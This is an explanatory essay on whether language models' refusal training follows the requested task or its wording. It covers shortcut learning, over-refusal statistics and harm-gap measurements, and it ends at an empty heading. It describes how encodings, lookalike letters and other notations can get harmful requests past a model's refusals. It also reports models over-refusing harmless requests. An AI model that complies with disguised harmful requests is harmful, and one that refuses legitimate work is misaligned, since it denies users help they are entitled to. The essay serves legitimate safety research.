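# Does refusal training follow the task or the words that describe it?

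## What refusal training teaches and how it can go wrong

Refusal training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests. Without it, a chat assistant built on such a model will attempt almost anything a user types, so developers show it many examples of requests to turn down. Most of those examples are written in ordinary sentences, but users can make the same request in another language, as code, over several messages, or as an instruction to operate software. Whether the model still refuses depends on whether it learned to recognise the task (what a correct answer would compute, produce or do) or the wording (the words, language, notation, format and tone in which such requests usually arrive).

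### How a model comes to refuse

Developers train a model in stages. The first and by far the largest is pretraining, in which the model predicts each next token (a word or a fragment of one) in an enormous body of text and adjusts its internal numbers to improve its predictions. Few developers publish what that text contains, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for the institute's model family of the same name. The pretraining mix contains 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 76 percent come from web pages, nearly 14 percent from academic PDFs and about 7 percent from program code. Most of the rest come from mathematical web pages and papers in LaTeX, the notation mathematicians use to typeset formulas.

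Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text but does not consistently answer questions or decline them. Post-training teaches it to do both. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes the usual sequence, which starts with supervised fine-tuning. Developers write or collect requests with good responses, and the model learns to imitate the responses. A refusal example at this stage is a harmful request followed by a polite refusal. The next stage uses preference data, in which each request has two responses, one marked as better. Developers can use these pairs to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which responses people prefer. During reinforcement learning, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimization is a shorter method that skips the reward model and trains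 the language model on the pairs themselves.

Developers add refusals to the preference data as the better response in a pair. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) reports trying two ways of building these pairs. The first paired a refusal written by a person with the model's own reply. The second, which the developers kept, used special instructions to get the model to write the refusal itself. In production, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers rarely run the training sequence only once; they keep revising the preference data, safety policies and reward models.

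Safety data makes up a small part of this training. For Olmo 3 Instruct, the chat version of the model, about 110,000 of 2.15 million fine-tuning prompts, or 5 percent, come from safety datasets. In the preference data, the figure is about 27,000 of 260,000. The reinforcement learning stage uses general chat, mathematics and code. Nearly half of the safety prompts in fine-tuning come from WildJailbreak, a dataset that *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced. It contains four kinds of prompt: plain harmful requests, plain harmless ones, disguised harmful ones, and harmless ones that look like disguised harmful ones. So at least some developers already train on more than the obvious cases.

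These few examples have a large effect. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, measured how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 gave unsafe answers after each stage of training. On SORRY-Bench, a test set of harmful requests, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0 percent of the time, the fine-tuned chat model 3.0 percent, and the finished model 3.9 percent. On a second test set, the figures were 35.4, 4.8 and 9.8 percent. The large drop came from two rounds of fine-tuning, because the chat model had already been fine-tuned for reasoning, also with safety examples. Preference training then made the model slightly less safe, and reinforcement learning only partly reversed this. Models in this family therefore learn to refuse almost entirely by imitation. Another language model judged one answer per request, so the small differences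 are less reliable than the large one.

Pretraining also affects refusal. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) describes an experiment that varied only the last stretch of pretraining text and then applied identical post-training. The paper reports that models whose last stretch was safety text lost less of their refusal in later training than models that ended on ordinary web text.

### Two rules that fit the same examples

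A score of 3 percent is good news about the requests in the test. It leaves open what the model is reacting to. The reason lies in the training objective, which Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write as a weighted sum of two errors:

loss = α × (error on harmful requests, where the right response is a refusal) + (1 − α) × (error on harmless requests, where the right response is an answer)

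The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much refusing counts relative to helping. Neither term represents what a request asks for. The model receives strings of tokens paired with the desired responses, and any rule that correctly separates the strings to refuse from those to answer reduces the error.

Suppose a developer wants an assistant that refuses to multiply numbers and helps with everything else. The first three rows below are the assistant's training data, and the fourth is a request it receives after training.

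| Request | Response in training | Task rule: refuse any request for a product | Wording rule: refuse any text containing "multiply" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply 6 by 7. | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Can you multiply 12 by 30 for me? | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Add 6 and 7. | answer | answer | answer |
| What do seven sixes come to? | none (new request) | refuse | answer |

Both rules give the correct answer on every training row and differ only on the new request. Nothing in the training data favours one rule over the other, and adding a thousand more rows of the same sort would not change that.

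Researchers call the general phenomenon shortcut learning. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under harder conditions. Their toy example uses pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars always sat at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: shape, number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and position. A simple network learned position. It scored well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than guessing once the shapes moved. Larger systems do the same with photographs. A network may classify cows well on grass but fail when one appears on a beach, because it was relying on the grass. Test items from the same source as the training items cannot expose a shortcut.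 That requires items on which the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers. For refusal, these are harmful requests that do not look like the harmful ones in training, and harmless requests that do.

Which rule a network learns depends partly on how easily it can extract each cue from the input. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates this property from how reliably a cue predicts the label, and finds that networks with as few as one hidden layer are biased towards the easily extracted cue. A word like "multiply" is much easier to extract than the fact that "seven sixes" is a product.

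The closest experiment on text is by Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*. They trained language models to sort sentences into two classes, using training data in which a grammatical rule and a surface rule both worked. In one task, every sentence in the first class had its main verb in the "-ing" form and contained the word "the", while sentences in the second class had neither property. The test sentences had one property without the other. The researchers built 20 such tasks and ran them on 13 models, whose pretraining ranged from 1 million to about 30 billion words. Most of the models could learn the grammatical rule well when it was the only one that worked. When both rules worked, every model except the largest mostly followed the surface rule, and even the largest often did. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* includes the same test on later small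 models, and *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports mostly the same preference.

A model can represent a property without using it, so showing that a model represents a request as harmful would not show that it refuses for that reason. More hopefully, a small amount of training data can change which rule a model uses. Warstadt and colleagues replaced a small fraction of the training data with sentences that fitted only the grammatical rule. The model pretrained on 1 billion words switched to that rule when the fraction was somewhere between 0.1 and 0.3 percent. Models with less pretraining needed more of these sentences, and the smallest never fully switched.

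The problem persists in current models, though they read more than a hundred times as much text as the largest of those. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced odd behaviour in Tülu 3, an open model, to particular groups of post-training examples. About 250 prompts asked when a person invented something they had not invented, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the model learned to deny the claim. It then also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, because the question format had become the cue. When the researchers retrained the model with fewer of these prompts, or added questions about real inventions, the wrong denials fell, while the rate of correct denials stayed above 90 percent. Most work of this kind lacks such a test of cause. The 250 prompts also come from CoCoNot, one of the three collections that make up Olmo 3's safety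 data. Murray and colleagues found misplaced behaviours of the same general type in the leading models of late 2025, but could not trace their origin without access to those models' training data. Their explanation is that post-training examples show that a behaviour should occur but seldom show where it should stop.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) were the first to state the problem systematically for refusal. They asked why models with extensive safety training still answered some requests that their developers had trained them to refuse, and proposed two causes.

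They called the first one "competing objectives." Developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and a request can make these aims conflict, so that refusing would score badly on the first two. They argued that more data would not remove the conflict, because the objective itself creates it. For example, the objective for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, penalised the model for drifting from the base model even while it was learning to be safe.

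Their second cause, mismatched generalization, bears directly on whether refusal follows the task or its wording. It occurs when a model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training does not reach. Pretraining text is far larger and more varied than safety data. Olmo 3, for example, was pretrained on trillions of tokens of web pages, code and LaTeX, while its safety data contained about a hundred thousand prompts. A model picks up a notation or file format from pretraining without anyone deciding to teach it, but safety examples in that notation exist only if somebody thought to make them. The model can therefore understand and follow a harmful request written in a notation where it has never seen a refusal.

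Wei and colleagues found failures of both kinds in GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, the strong models of early 2023. When they sent requests in an unusual encoding, the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand them, while GPT-4 understood them and sometimes complied. GPT-4's greater ability had created a weakness that GPT-3.5 Turbo was too limited to have. They concluded that scale alone would not fix such weaknesses and argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they guard.

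They acknowledge a weakness in the argument. Nobody outside the companies could inspect those models' safety data, so the claim that it lacked unusual forms is an inference from the models' behaviour. Datasets such as WildJailbreak have since widened the range of forms in training. Mismatched generalization also doesn't specify where the failure occurs. The model may not represent the unfamiliar request as harmful, or it may represent the harm without connecting it to refusal, much as Warstadt and colleagues' models could represent a grammatical feature without using it. These failures would call for different repairs, but the model answers in both cases, so telling them apart requires looking at its internal numbers.

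### Activations and directions

A model turns each token of its input into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer recalculates every token's list, drawing on the lists of the tokens before it, so the numbers at the end of a sentence come to reflect the whole sentence. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. An activation is like a point on a map with thousands of coordinates instead of two, and a direction is a way of moving across that map. To find a direction, researchers can average the activations for each of two groups of requests and subtract one average from the other. They can then measure how far a new request lies along the direction to see which group it resembles. They can also add the direction to an activation, or remove it, and see whether the model's output changes. A change in output is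 stronger evidence than resemblance because it shows that the model uses the direction. Researchers have found directions for refusal that pass this test.

### The two errors

A model that refuses based on wording makes two kinds of mistakes, and the toy assistant makes both. It answers "What do seven sixes come to?" because none of the requests it was trained to refuse were worded that way. This kind of mistake is serious when a model understands a harmful request in an unfamiliar form and fulfils it. The assistant also refuses "How fast do rabbits multiply?" because it contains the word "multiply", though the question involves no arithmetic. This is over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one.

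Refusal examples can directly produce the second error. Xue and colleagues point out that a harmful request is mostly made of harmless parts. Somebody who wants help with a fake testimonial video may write "Can you help me" and "create a video", and training links those phrases to refusal along with the deceptive part. When Xue and colleagues removed the harmful content from such requests, a model trained only on refusals still refused every harmless remainder. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) suggests that the stock phrasing of refusals in safety datasets may also contribute to the error.

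Developers can trade one error for the other without changing the rule the model has learned. A larger α, or a longer list of alarming words in the training data, makes the model refuse more of everything. Because it is more cautious overall, it refuses more harmful requests, including some in unfamiliar forms, but it also refuses more harmless ones, such as questions about rabbits.

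## What counts as the same task

The rabbit question and the seven sixes count as mistakes only if we can tell which requests are for the same task. This is easy for sums, but harder when a request involves running code or someone else's property, or could serve both good and bad ends. No procedure can correctly decide for every pair of programs whether they do the same thing.

### Wording, literal meaning, task and purpose

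In the request "Can you write 'lamp' backwards?", the wording is the English sentence, including its polite tone. The literal meaning is a yes-or-no question about ability. The task is to produce "pmal", so replying "Yes, I can" would not complete it. The purpose is whatever the requester wants "pmal" for, perhaps a word puzzle or a password.

"I'd love to see 'lamp' backwards" literally describes a wish, but it asks for the same task as a direct instruction to write the word backwards. The same sentence can also be used for different purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which could be a prediction, a command or a threat, and listeners have to use the context to tell which.

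Computer scientists have a precise notion of sameness for programs. Two programs are extensionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input, however they are written. In *When are two algorithms the same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) discuss two versions of Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others, one using division and the other repeated subtraction. They argue that people can reasonably disagree about whether these are one algorithm, and that no precise definition would settle all such cases. A 2025 paper with the same title calls extensional equivalence too coarse for comparing algorithms because it treats a fast method and a brute-force search for the same problem as equivalent.

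For refusal, the coarse notion is usually right, because the requester gets the same number whichever method is used. The exception is a request for the method itself, such as "Show me how to do it by subtraction", where a correct answer must include the steps.

A single answer is not enough to identify a task, though. Reversing "lamp" gives "pmal", but so does copying out "pmal", which involves no reversing. A developer would allow the copying request if they objected only to reversing, but not if they objected to the string "pmal". This distinction matters for harmful requests, where developers often object to the output itself.

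### When refusal tracks the task

Let T(x) be the task that prompt x asks for, and R(x) the probability that the model refuses x. R is a probability because models choose their words partly at random, and may refuse a prompt on one try and answer it on the next. Refusal tracks the task if it meets two conditions:

1. Consistency: if T(x) = T(y) and the context is the same, then R(x) = R(y).
2. Selectivity: if the model should refuse T(x) and should not refuse T(y), then R(x) is higher than R(y).

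The context is everything else relevant to the decision, including the developer's instructions, earlier messages, and any evidence of who is asking and why. In an experiment, "equal" means equal within sampling error. Selectivity is measured by the harm gap, which is the difference in refusal rate between matched harmful and harmless requests.

Both conditions apply only if the model can do the task in the form given. A model that can't read French may answer a French request with nonsense, which isn't evidence of whether its refusals follow the task or the words. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to Wei and colleagues' encoded requests aren't evidence either, for the same reason.

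Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse to reverse strings (sequences of characters) and to help with everything else, and every reversal request in the training data contains the English word "reverse". The table compares three models this training could produce. The word-reader refuses any text containing "reverse", and the task-reader refuses any request for a reversed string. The third model refuses everything.

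| Form | Request | Word-reader | Task-reader | Refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Reverse the string "lamp". | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| French | Écris « lamp » à l'envers. | answer | refuse | refuse |
| Python | What is the value of `"lamp"[::-1]`? | answer | refuse | refuse |
| Recursive notation | f(empty) = empty, and f(cw) = f(w)c, where c is the first letter and w the rest. What is f(lamp)? | answer | refuse | refuse |
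| Named variable | Let s be "lamp". Write s from its last letter to its first. | answer | refuse | refuse |
| Lookalike | How do I reverse the charges on a phone call? | refuse | answer | refuse |

The first five requests all have the answer "pmal". In the Python version, the part in square brackets steps through the string backwards. The recursive rule moves the first letter to the back and repeats on what is left, so f(lamp) becomes f(amp)l, then f(mp)al, f(p)mal, and finally pmal. Reversing the charges means having the person who receives a call pay for it, which doesn't involve a string.

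The word-reader fails on consistency because it refuses the English request but answers the other four versions. It also fails on selectivity because it refuses the harmless phone question and reverses the string in French. The model that refuses everything (R = 1 throughout) and a model that never refuses (R = 0 throughout) are both perfectly consistent but have no selectivity. A study that checked only whether refusals agree across forms would therefore give both a perfect score, even though neither has learned anything about the task.

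Some reformulations don't distinguish a model that refuses based on the task from one that refuses based on the trigger word. For example, a request that uses Python's `reversed` function contains the trigger word, so both models would refuse it.

### Side effects, permission and dual use

If two programs both return "pmal" but one also deletes the file where "lamp" was stored, no user would accept that they do the same task. So the definition of a task includes what a correct answer would do. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives a definition that can cover such cases. For each input, it lists the visible operations a program performs, in order, followed by the answer if there is one. Two programs are equivalent if their lists match on every input. If deletion counts as a visible operation, the deleting program has an extra entry, so the two programs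 are not equivalent. Euclid's two methods are equivalent because internal steps and running time are not listed. Somebody still has to choose what to list. Running time may matter, for instance, if an observer could work out a secret from it.

Permission is a harder case. A script that copies every message in a mailbox makes a backup when the owner runs it, and steals the mail when a stranger does. The code is identical and so are its operations, so the task is the same. The context has changed, however, and R may rightly change with it. One could instead write permission into the task, so that copying one's own mail and copying someone else's are two tasks. But if every difference that might justify a different verdict became a difference in task, consistency would hold by definition and there would be nothing to test. (Whether training done under one authorization transfers to another is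 a separate, empirical question.)

In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) divide the problem in much the same way. They count a program as dangerous if it behaves exactly like a program already known to be dangerous. Computation can establish at most that the two programs do the same thing. Franco and Gershenson treat choosing the known dangerous program as an ethical matter, since people can disagree about what is dangerous. For example, Alice may consider a program safe because it damages only Bob.

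The same dual-use request can serve different purposes. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a question about the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The person asking might be planning a holiday show, doing a school project or building explosives. The answer is the same number in each case, and the prompt does not show which case it is.

### One task with three purposes

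*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, July 2026) presents a test set that deliberately varies the purpose of a task. The team wrote 805 prompts in 115 groups, with the help of language models. Each group has a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of one task, plus four rewordings of the ambiguous version. Four human annotators confirmed that the three versions in each group were about the same topic.

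Within each group, Uppaal and colleagues want full help for the benign prompt, limited help for the ambiguous one, and a refusal or redirection for the malicious one. A model that decided what to refuse from the task alone could not get a whole group right. The consistency condition must therefore hold purpose fixed as part of the context, and a fair reformulation must preserve the stated purpose along with the task.

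The 20 models in the study did not adjust well. Uppaal and colleagues scored each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness, with unsafe answers scoring 0. The models averaged 0.42, and the best, GPT-5.4, reached 0.56. Malicious prompts lower these figures because there is often little a model can safely offer, but the average on ambiguous prompts alone was only 0.48. GPT-5.4 and the far smaller Llama 3.1 8B gave safe answers about equally often overall, but GPT-5.4 was more often safe on all three versions of the same task.

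The rewordings test consistency directly because they keep both the task and the ambiguity. On average, a model answered all five wordings safely in 53 percent of groups and all five unsafely in 21 percent. In the remaining 25 percent, it answered some safely and others unsafely. Some of that variation may be chance, because most of the models ran at default settings, which can produce different answers to the same prompt.

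Only about 2 percent of answers to the ambiguous prompts were refusals, so very little of the variation was in refusal, and R was close to zero almost everywhere. R therefore doesn't capture most of the differences that matter for dual-use requests, since a model could satisfy the consistency condition while its answers varied between safe and unsafe.

The kind of help the model gave made more difference. In 54 percent of answers, the model recast the request as a safer task and helped with that, and 19 percent of these answers were unsafe. Another 22 percent of answers stayed on the original topic but kept to generalities, and 58 percent of these were unsafe, compared with 52 percent of direct answers. A language model graded the answers. In a check on one model's answers, it rated the harm in replies to ambiguous prompts 0.71 points lower than people did on a scale from 0 to 3, so the true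 unsafe rates may be higher.

### Rice's theorem and the limits of filtering

Everything so far assumes that somebody can tell which task a prompt asks for. When the prompt contains a program, there is a mathematical limit on this, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation. For string reversal, the argument runs as follows:

1. Whether a program reverses its input depends on what the program does and not on how it is written. If two programs behave identically, either both reverse their input or neither does.
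2. Some programs reverse their input and some do not.
3. No procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. This is Alan Turing's result on the halting problem.
4. Suppose a procedure D could always tell whether a program reverses its input. Take any program A and any input i, and write a new program B that first runs A on i, ignores the result, and then reverses whatever string B was given. If A stops on i, B reverses strings. If A runs forever, B never reaches the reversing step.
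5. Applying D to B would therefore reveal whether A stops on i. By premise 3 no procedure can always do that, so D cannot exist.

The same construction works for any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, not just reversal. By Rice's theorem, a procedure that always reaches a verdict, and gives the same verdict on any two programs that behave alike, must give the same verdict on every program. A model can therefore be perfectly consistent over all possible programs only if it refuses everything or nothing.

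Applying this theorem to filters also requires assuming that users can put any program into a request and that whether to refuse depends on what the program does. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) accept both assumptions and conclude that no filter on a model's inputs or outputs can reliably detect every impermissible program. They admit that the theorem "does not technically apply" to real computers, whose memory is finite. They show separately that, for texts of limited length, a filter cannot separate allowed from forbidden outputs if the model can apply any reversible encoding and the filter has no information about which encodings the recipient can undo.

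Franco and Gershenson show that when an agent's memory and running time are bounded, a procedure can determine whether it will ever run a dangerous program. This is often impractical, because the problem is PSPACE-complete and no known method solves such problems quickly in every case. A check with a time limit will also pass a copy of a dangerous program that idles until the check is over and then does what the original does.

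Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, consider a filter that reads prompts before a more powerful model does. Their proof uses a standard cryptographic puzzle that is quick to make but takes a set amount of computing to solve. When only the model has enough computing power to solve the puzzle, there are models for which the filter cannot tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. They concede that the models in the proof may behave in contrived ways, so the result shows that a filter can fail, but not that filters on ordinary models do. The imbalance in computing power is common, however. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) points out that a filter is typically a light classifier or makes only a few calls to the model, while the model can reason about the same prompt at length.

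### Judging only the tasks a model can do

When deciding whether to refuse, a model needs to judge only the tasks it can carry out, not every possible program, since it cannot fulfil the others. To carry out a task, it has to work out what the task is. A model that has produced "pmal" from the recursive definition has already done all the computing needed to recognise a reversal.

This reply answers the undecidability objection wherever the model does the whole task itself. A model writes a limited number of tokens, and we can determine what a computation does in a fixed number of steps by running it for that many steps. The reply also avoids Ball and colleagues' result on prompt filters, which requires a filter weaker than the model. They similarly conclude that judgment has to be in the same system as the intelligence. Nor does undecidability excuse a model that refuses to reverse a string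 when asked in English and then does it when asked in French, because the model plainly understood the French.

Judging a task can still take as much computation as doing it. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right about a program's first T steps must take roughly T steps on some programs. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted, so any early verdict is wrong. Pérez-Acle built such programs against eight checkers, and only the checker that ran its program for the full time was right. Such programs are rare unless someone writes them deliberately. Among 2.2 million random short programs, 1.6 percent performed the forbidden operation, typically within the first six steps, and a 128-step test caught all of them.

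When the output is text, a model can work out the answer first and still withhold it. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose a similar design for any system that is certain to finish. A judge function checks each output and replaces any it rejects with an approved one. They expect writing the judge to be the main difficulty, since knowing exactly what an output is does not settle whether it is harmful. This approach does not work for actions such as deleting a file, unless the model tries them on an isolated copy first.

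A model can judge a task correctly and still fail to act on that judgment. Uppaal and colleagues took the ambiguous prompts that each model had answered unsafely and asked the same model what kind of response would be appropriate. Some models mostly chose an unrestricted answer, so they had not seen the risk. Others, notably GPT-5.4, more often chose a limited answer or a refusal, although they had given unsafe detail the first time.

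The reply fails outright when a model writes a program for someone else to run. Pérez-Acle's example is a program of a few lines that checks each even number above 2 and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Whether it ever performs that operation depends on Goldbach's conjecture, which was still open in November 2026. The cautious policy is to approve only code that can be proved safe, as the Linux kernel's checker for extension programs (eBPF) does. That policy necessarily rejects some safe programs. It can also accept one program and reject another that does the same thing, because only the first is written in a way the checker can verify.

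## How to measure whether refusals follow the task

Suppose a tester sends the string-reversal assistant 100 reversal requests written in Python and counts 99 refusals. The assistant may have recognised the reversals, or it may refuse everything written in Python. To find out which, the tester can also send 100 harmless Python requests, such as ones asking for the length of a string. An assistant that recognises reversals will answer these.

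Most published tests of transformed requests leave out harmless ones. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed eleven papers on transformed requests and found only one that reported how often models wrongly rejected harmless requests in the same form. Wei and colleagues (2023) tried a harmless request with each of their transformations and noticed that one model sometimes refused it, but one request is too few to estimate a refusal rate. XSTest and OR-Bench, two widely used tests of over-refusal, contain only untransformed requests.

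### The harm gap in four models

Zhang and colleagues ran the missing half of the test. They used JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones matched to them by theme. The matching means that a model can't separate the two groups by subject alone. They sent every request to four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, in three conditions:

- plain: the request as written
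- template: the same readable text, inside a message announcing that it is encoded
- encoded: the same template, around text in which lookalike letters from another alphabet replace some of the originals

A language model judged the answers. It counted an answer as a refusal if it declined the request, merely repeated it, or had nothing to do with it. For each condition, the harm gap is then:

harm gap = (refusal rate on harmful requests) − (refusal rate on harmless requests)

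A gap of +1 means the model refuses every harmful request and no harmless ones. A gap of 0 means it refuses both kinds equally often.

| Model | Harmful: plain | Harmful: encoded | Harmless: plain | Harmless: encoded | Plain gap | Encoded gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.99 | +0.82 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.30 | +0.81 | +0.61 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.16 | 0.48 | +0.79 | +0.45 |
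| Mistral-7B | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.63 | +0.37 | +0.28 |

On plain text, Llama and Qwen are almost identical. Under the encoding, Llama stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. It refused 99 of the 100 harmless requests and the same share of harmful ones, so the gap between its two refusal rates is 0.99 − 0.99 = 0.00. Qwen's gap is 0.91 − 0.30 = +0.61, three quarters of its gap on plain text. A test of harmful requests alone would put Llama ahead, at 0.99 to 0.91.

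Under the encoding, Mistral's refusals rose from 38 to 91 for harmful requests and from 1 to 63 for harmless ones. Looking only at harmful requests is even more misleading here, because altering the letters would seem to have made the model safer. The fall in Mistral's gap is small enough to be chance, but the falls for the other three models are not.

One could defend Llama's behaviour, since few people have a legitimate reason to send text in lookalike letters. Zhang and colleagues take no position on that. Their point is that a score that comes out about equal for Llama and Qwen doesn't reflect the main difference between them, whether or not Llama's behaviour is justified.

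### Template or characters

The encoded condition changes both the message around the request and the letters inside it. The template condition separates their effects. The drop in the gap from plain to template is the loss due to the template, and the drop from template to encoded is the loss due to the characters. Zhang and colleagues measured all three conditions in a separate run, so the figures differ slightly from those above.

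| Model | Plain gap | Template gap | Encoded gap | Lost to template | Lost to characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.83 | +0.16 | −0.01 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.82 | +0.80 | +0.55 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Tülu-3-8B | +0.80 | +0.52 | +0.43 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.36 | +0.48 | +0.27 | −0.12 | 0.21 |

Llama lost most of its gap before any letters were altered. It refused 83 of 100 harmless requests in readable English because a message said they were encoded. The message had little effect on Qwen, which refused 12, about as many as in plain text, but altering the letters raised that to 33. So the two models reacted to different parts of the wording. The reason is unknown, because the models differ in pretraining, refusal examples and training methods, and comparing finished models cannot show which of these matters.

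### The same model at three stages of training

Tülu 3 allows a cleaner comparison because its developers released the model after each stage of post-training. Zhang and colleagues tested all three versions, which start from the same base model. The last stage is reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check.

| After | Plain: harmful | Plain: harmless | Plain gap | Encoded: harmful | Encoded: harmless | Encoded gap | Shortfall |
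|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.00 | 0.45 | +0.55 | 0.99 | 0.79 | +0.20 | 0.35 |
| Preference training | 0.96 | 0.17 | +0.79 | 0.90 | 0.61 | +0.29 | 0.50 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.96 | 0.16 | +0.80 | 0.94 | 0.48 | +0.46 | 0.34 |

From the first version to the last, the plain gap rose by 0.25 and the encoded gap by 0.26, so the shortfall between them barely changed overall. It widened during preference training, which mainly improved the plain gap, and narrowed when reinforcement learning improved the encoded gap. Later training therefore improved refusals of encoded requests, but never to the plain-text level.

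Someone who tested only encoded harmful requests would have missed the improvement. Refusals of those requests fell from 99 to 94. That drop could be due to chance, and if it is real, it looks like a slight loss of safety.

Nearly all the improvement came from fewer refusals of harmless requests, which raises a doubt about the harm gap itself. A gap can widen because a model gets better at telling harmful from harmless, or because a model that refused too much becomes less ready to refuse anything. Psychologists separate these two with signal detection theory, and Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, apply it to refusal. With H as the refusal rate on harmful requests and F as the rate on harmless ones, they compute:

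d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so 0.50 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes about 1. A higher d′ means the model separates the two kinds of request better, and a lower c means it is more likely to refuse both kinds.

With the usual small correction for rates of 0 or 1, this formula gives a d′ of about 2.7 for Tülu's plain-text results, both after fine-tuning and at the end of training. Under the encoding, d′ rises from 1.4 to 1.6. By this measure, the later stages mostly made the model less ready to refuse. For Mistral, the two measures disagree in the other direction. Its harm gap barely fell under the encoding, but its d′ dropped from about 1.9 to 1.0. These figures are rough, since they assume bell curves of equal width and some depend on one or two requests out of 100. Papers should report both refusal rates so that readers can calculate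 either measure.

Gupta and Tanwisuth found a similar pattern when they changed only the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. All 13 models were more inclined to refuse under prompts that stressed refusing than under prompts that stressed answering. The effect on d′ was smaller and varied by model. They tested the three leading commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra, on only 28 to 30 requests each.

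### A second encoding

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with a bold alphabet used in mathematical notation, and the results differed from those with the first encoding. Llama's gap was +0.18 instead of 0.00, so the complete loss of its gap in the first test depended on the lookalike letters as well as on the model. Qwen's gap was +0.77, nearly as large as in plain text, and Tülu's was +0.38. Mistral could not read the bold letters.

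The type of error also changed with the lettering. With lookalike letters, the models refused too many harmless requests. With bold letters, Tülu refused only 44 of the 100 harmful requests, compared with 95 in plain text, and Llama refused 59. Mismatched generalization predicts this second failure. A test using only harmful requests would have caught it, but would have missed the excess refusals of harmless requests.

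All four models date from 2024 and are small by current standards, and Zhang and colleagues make no claim about larger ones. They also set the thresholds for their checks using the same 200 requests for which they report results. Their results are good evidence that testing only harmful requests can give a badly misleading score, but they don't show how often the leading models of late 2026 refuse harmless requests in unusual forms.

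### Can the model read the form?

Refusals are evidence only if the model can read the request, so Zhang and colleagues asked each model to decode and restate the altered text. With lookalike letters, the models succeeded on 88 to 98 percent of harmful requests. Their success rates on harmless requests were within two percentage points of those on harmful ones, except for Tülu, which restated 78 percent of harmless requests and 88 percent of harmful ones. That difference could have slightly inflated Tülu's encoded gap. Mistral restated none of the bold text but refused all 200 requests written in it, so it would have scored perfectly on the harmful ones.

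In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, Maddula (2026) measured how much apparent safety comes from this kind of failure. Five small models answered 300 harmful requests in plain text and in six altered forms. Maddula scored each answer as harmful help, a safe response, a failure to understand, or unclear, rather than just safe or unsafe. In plain text, 22.9 percent of answers gave harmful help. In the three hardest-to-read forms, this fell to between 0.1 and 2.4 percent, while failures to understand rose to between 34 and 66 percent. One model said it had decoded a request about breaking into a computer system and then gave a recipe for tomato sauce.

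Maddula also tracked the 343 requests that had received harmful help in plain text. In the hardest form, models failed to understand 299 of them and responded safely to only 34. A two-way score would have counted nearly all of these as improvements. A human check suggested that the automatic judge somewhat overstated the failures. Maddula sent no harmless requests, so the study doesn't show whether models also misread harmless text in these forms.

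Discarding the requests that a model misread is risky, as *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) explains. Translation affects which requests a model understands, so the ones that remain are no longer a fair sample and may be easier than the rest. The paper reports tests in which parts of a request were in Spanish or Chinese. Gemini recovered the full content of 70 percent of these mixed requests. Keeping only the requests it had understood changed the estimated effect from 5.3 percentage points in both languages to 4.6 for Spanish and 6.0 for Chinese. The filtered result is useful as a check beside the full result but should not replace it.

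### How much would change by chance?

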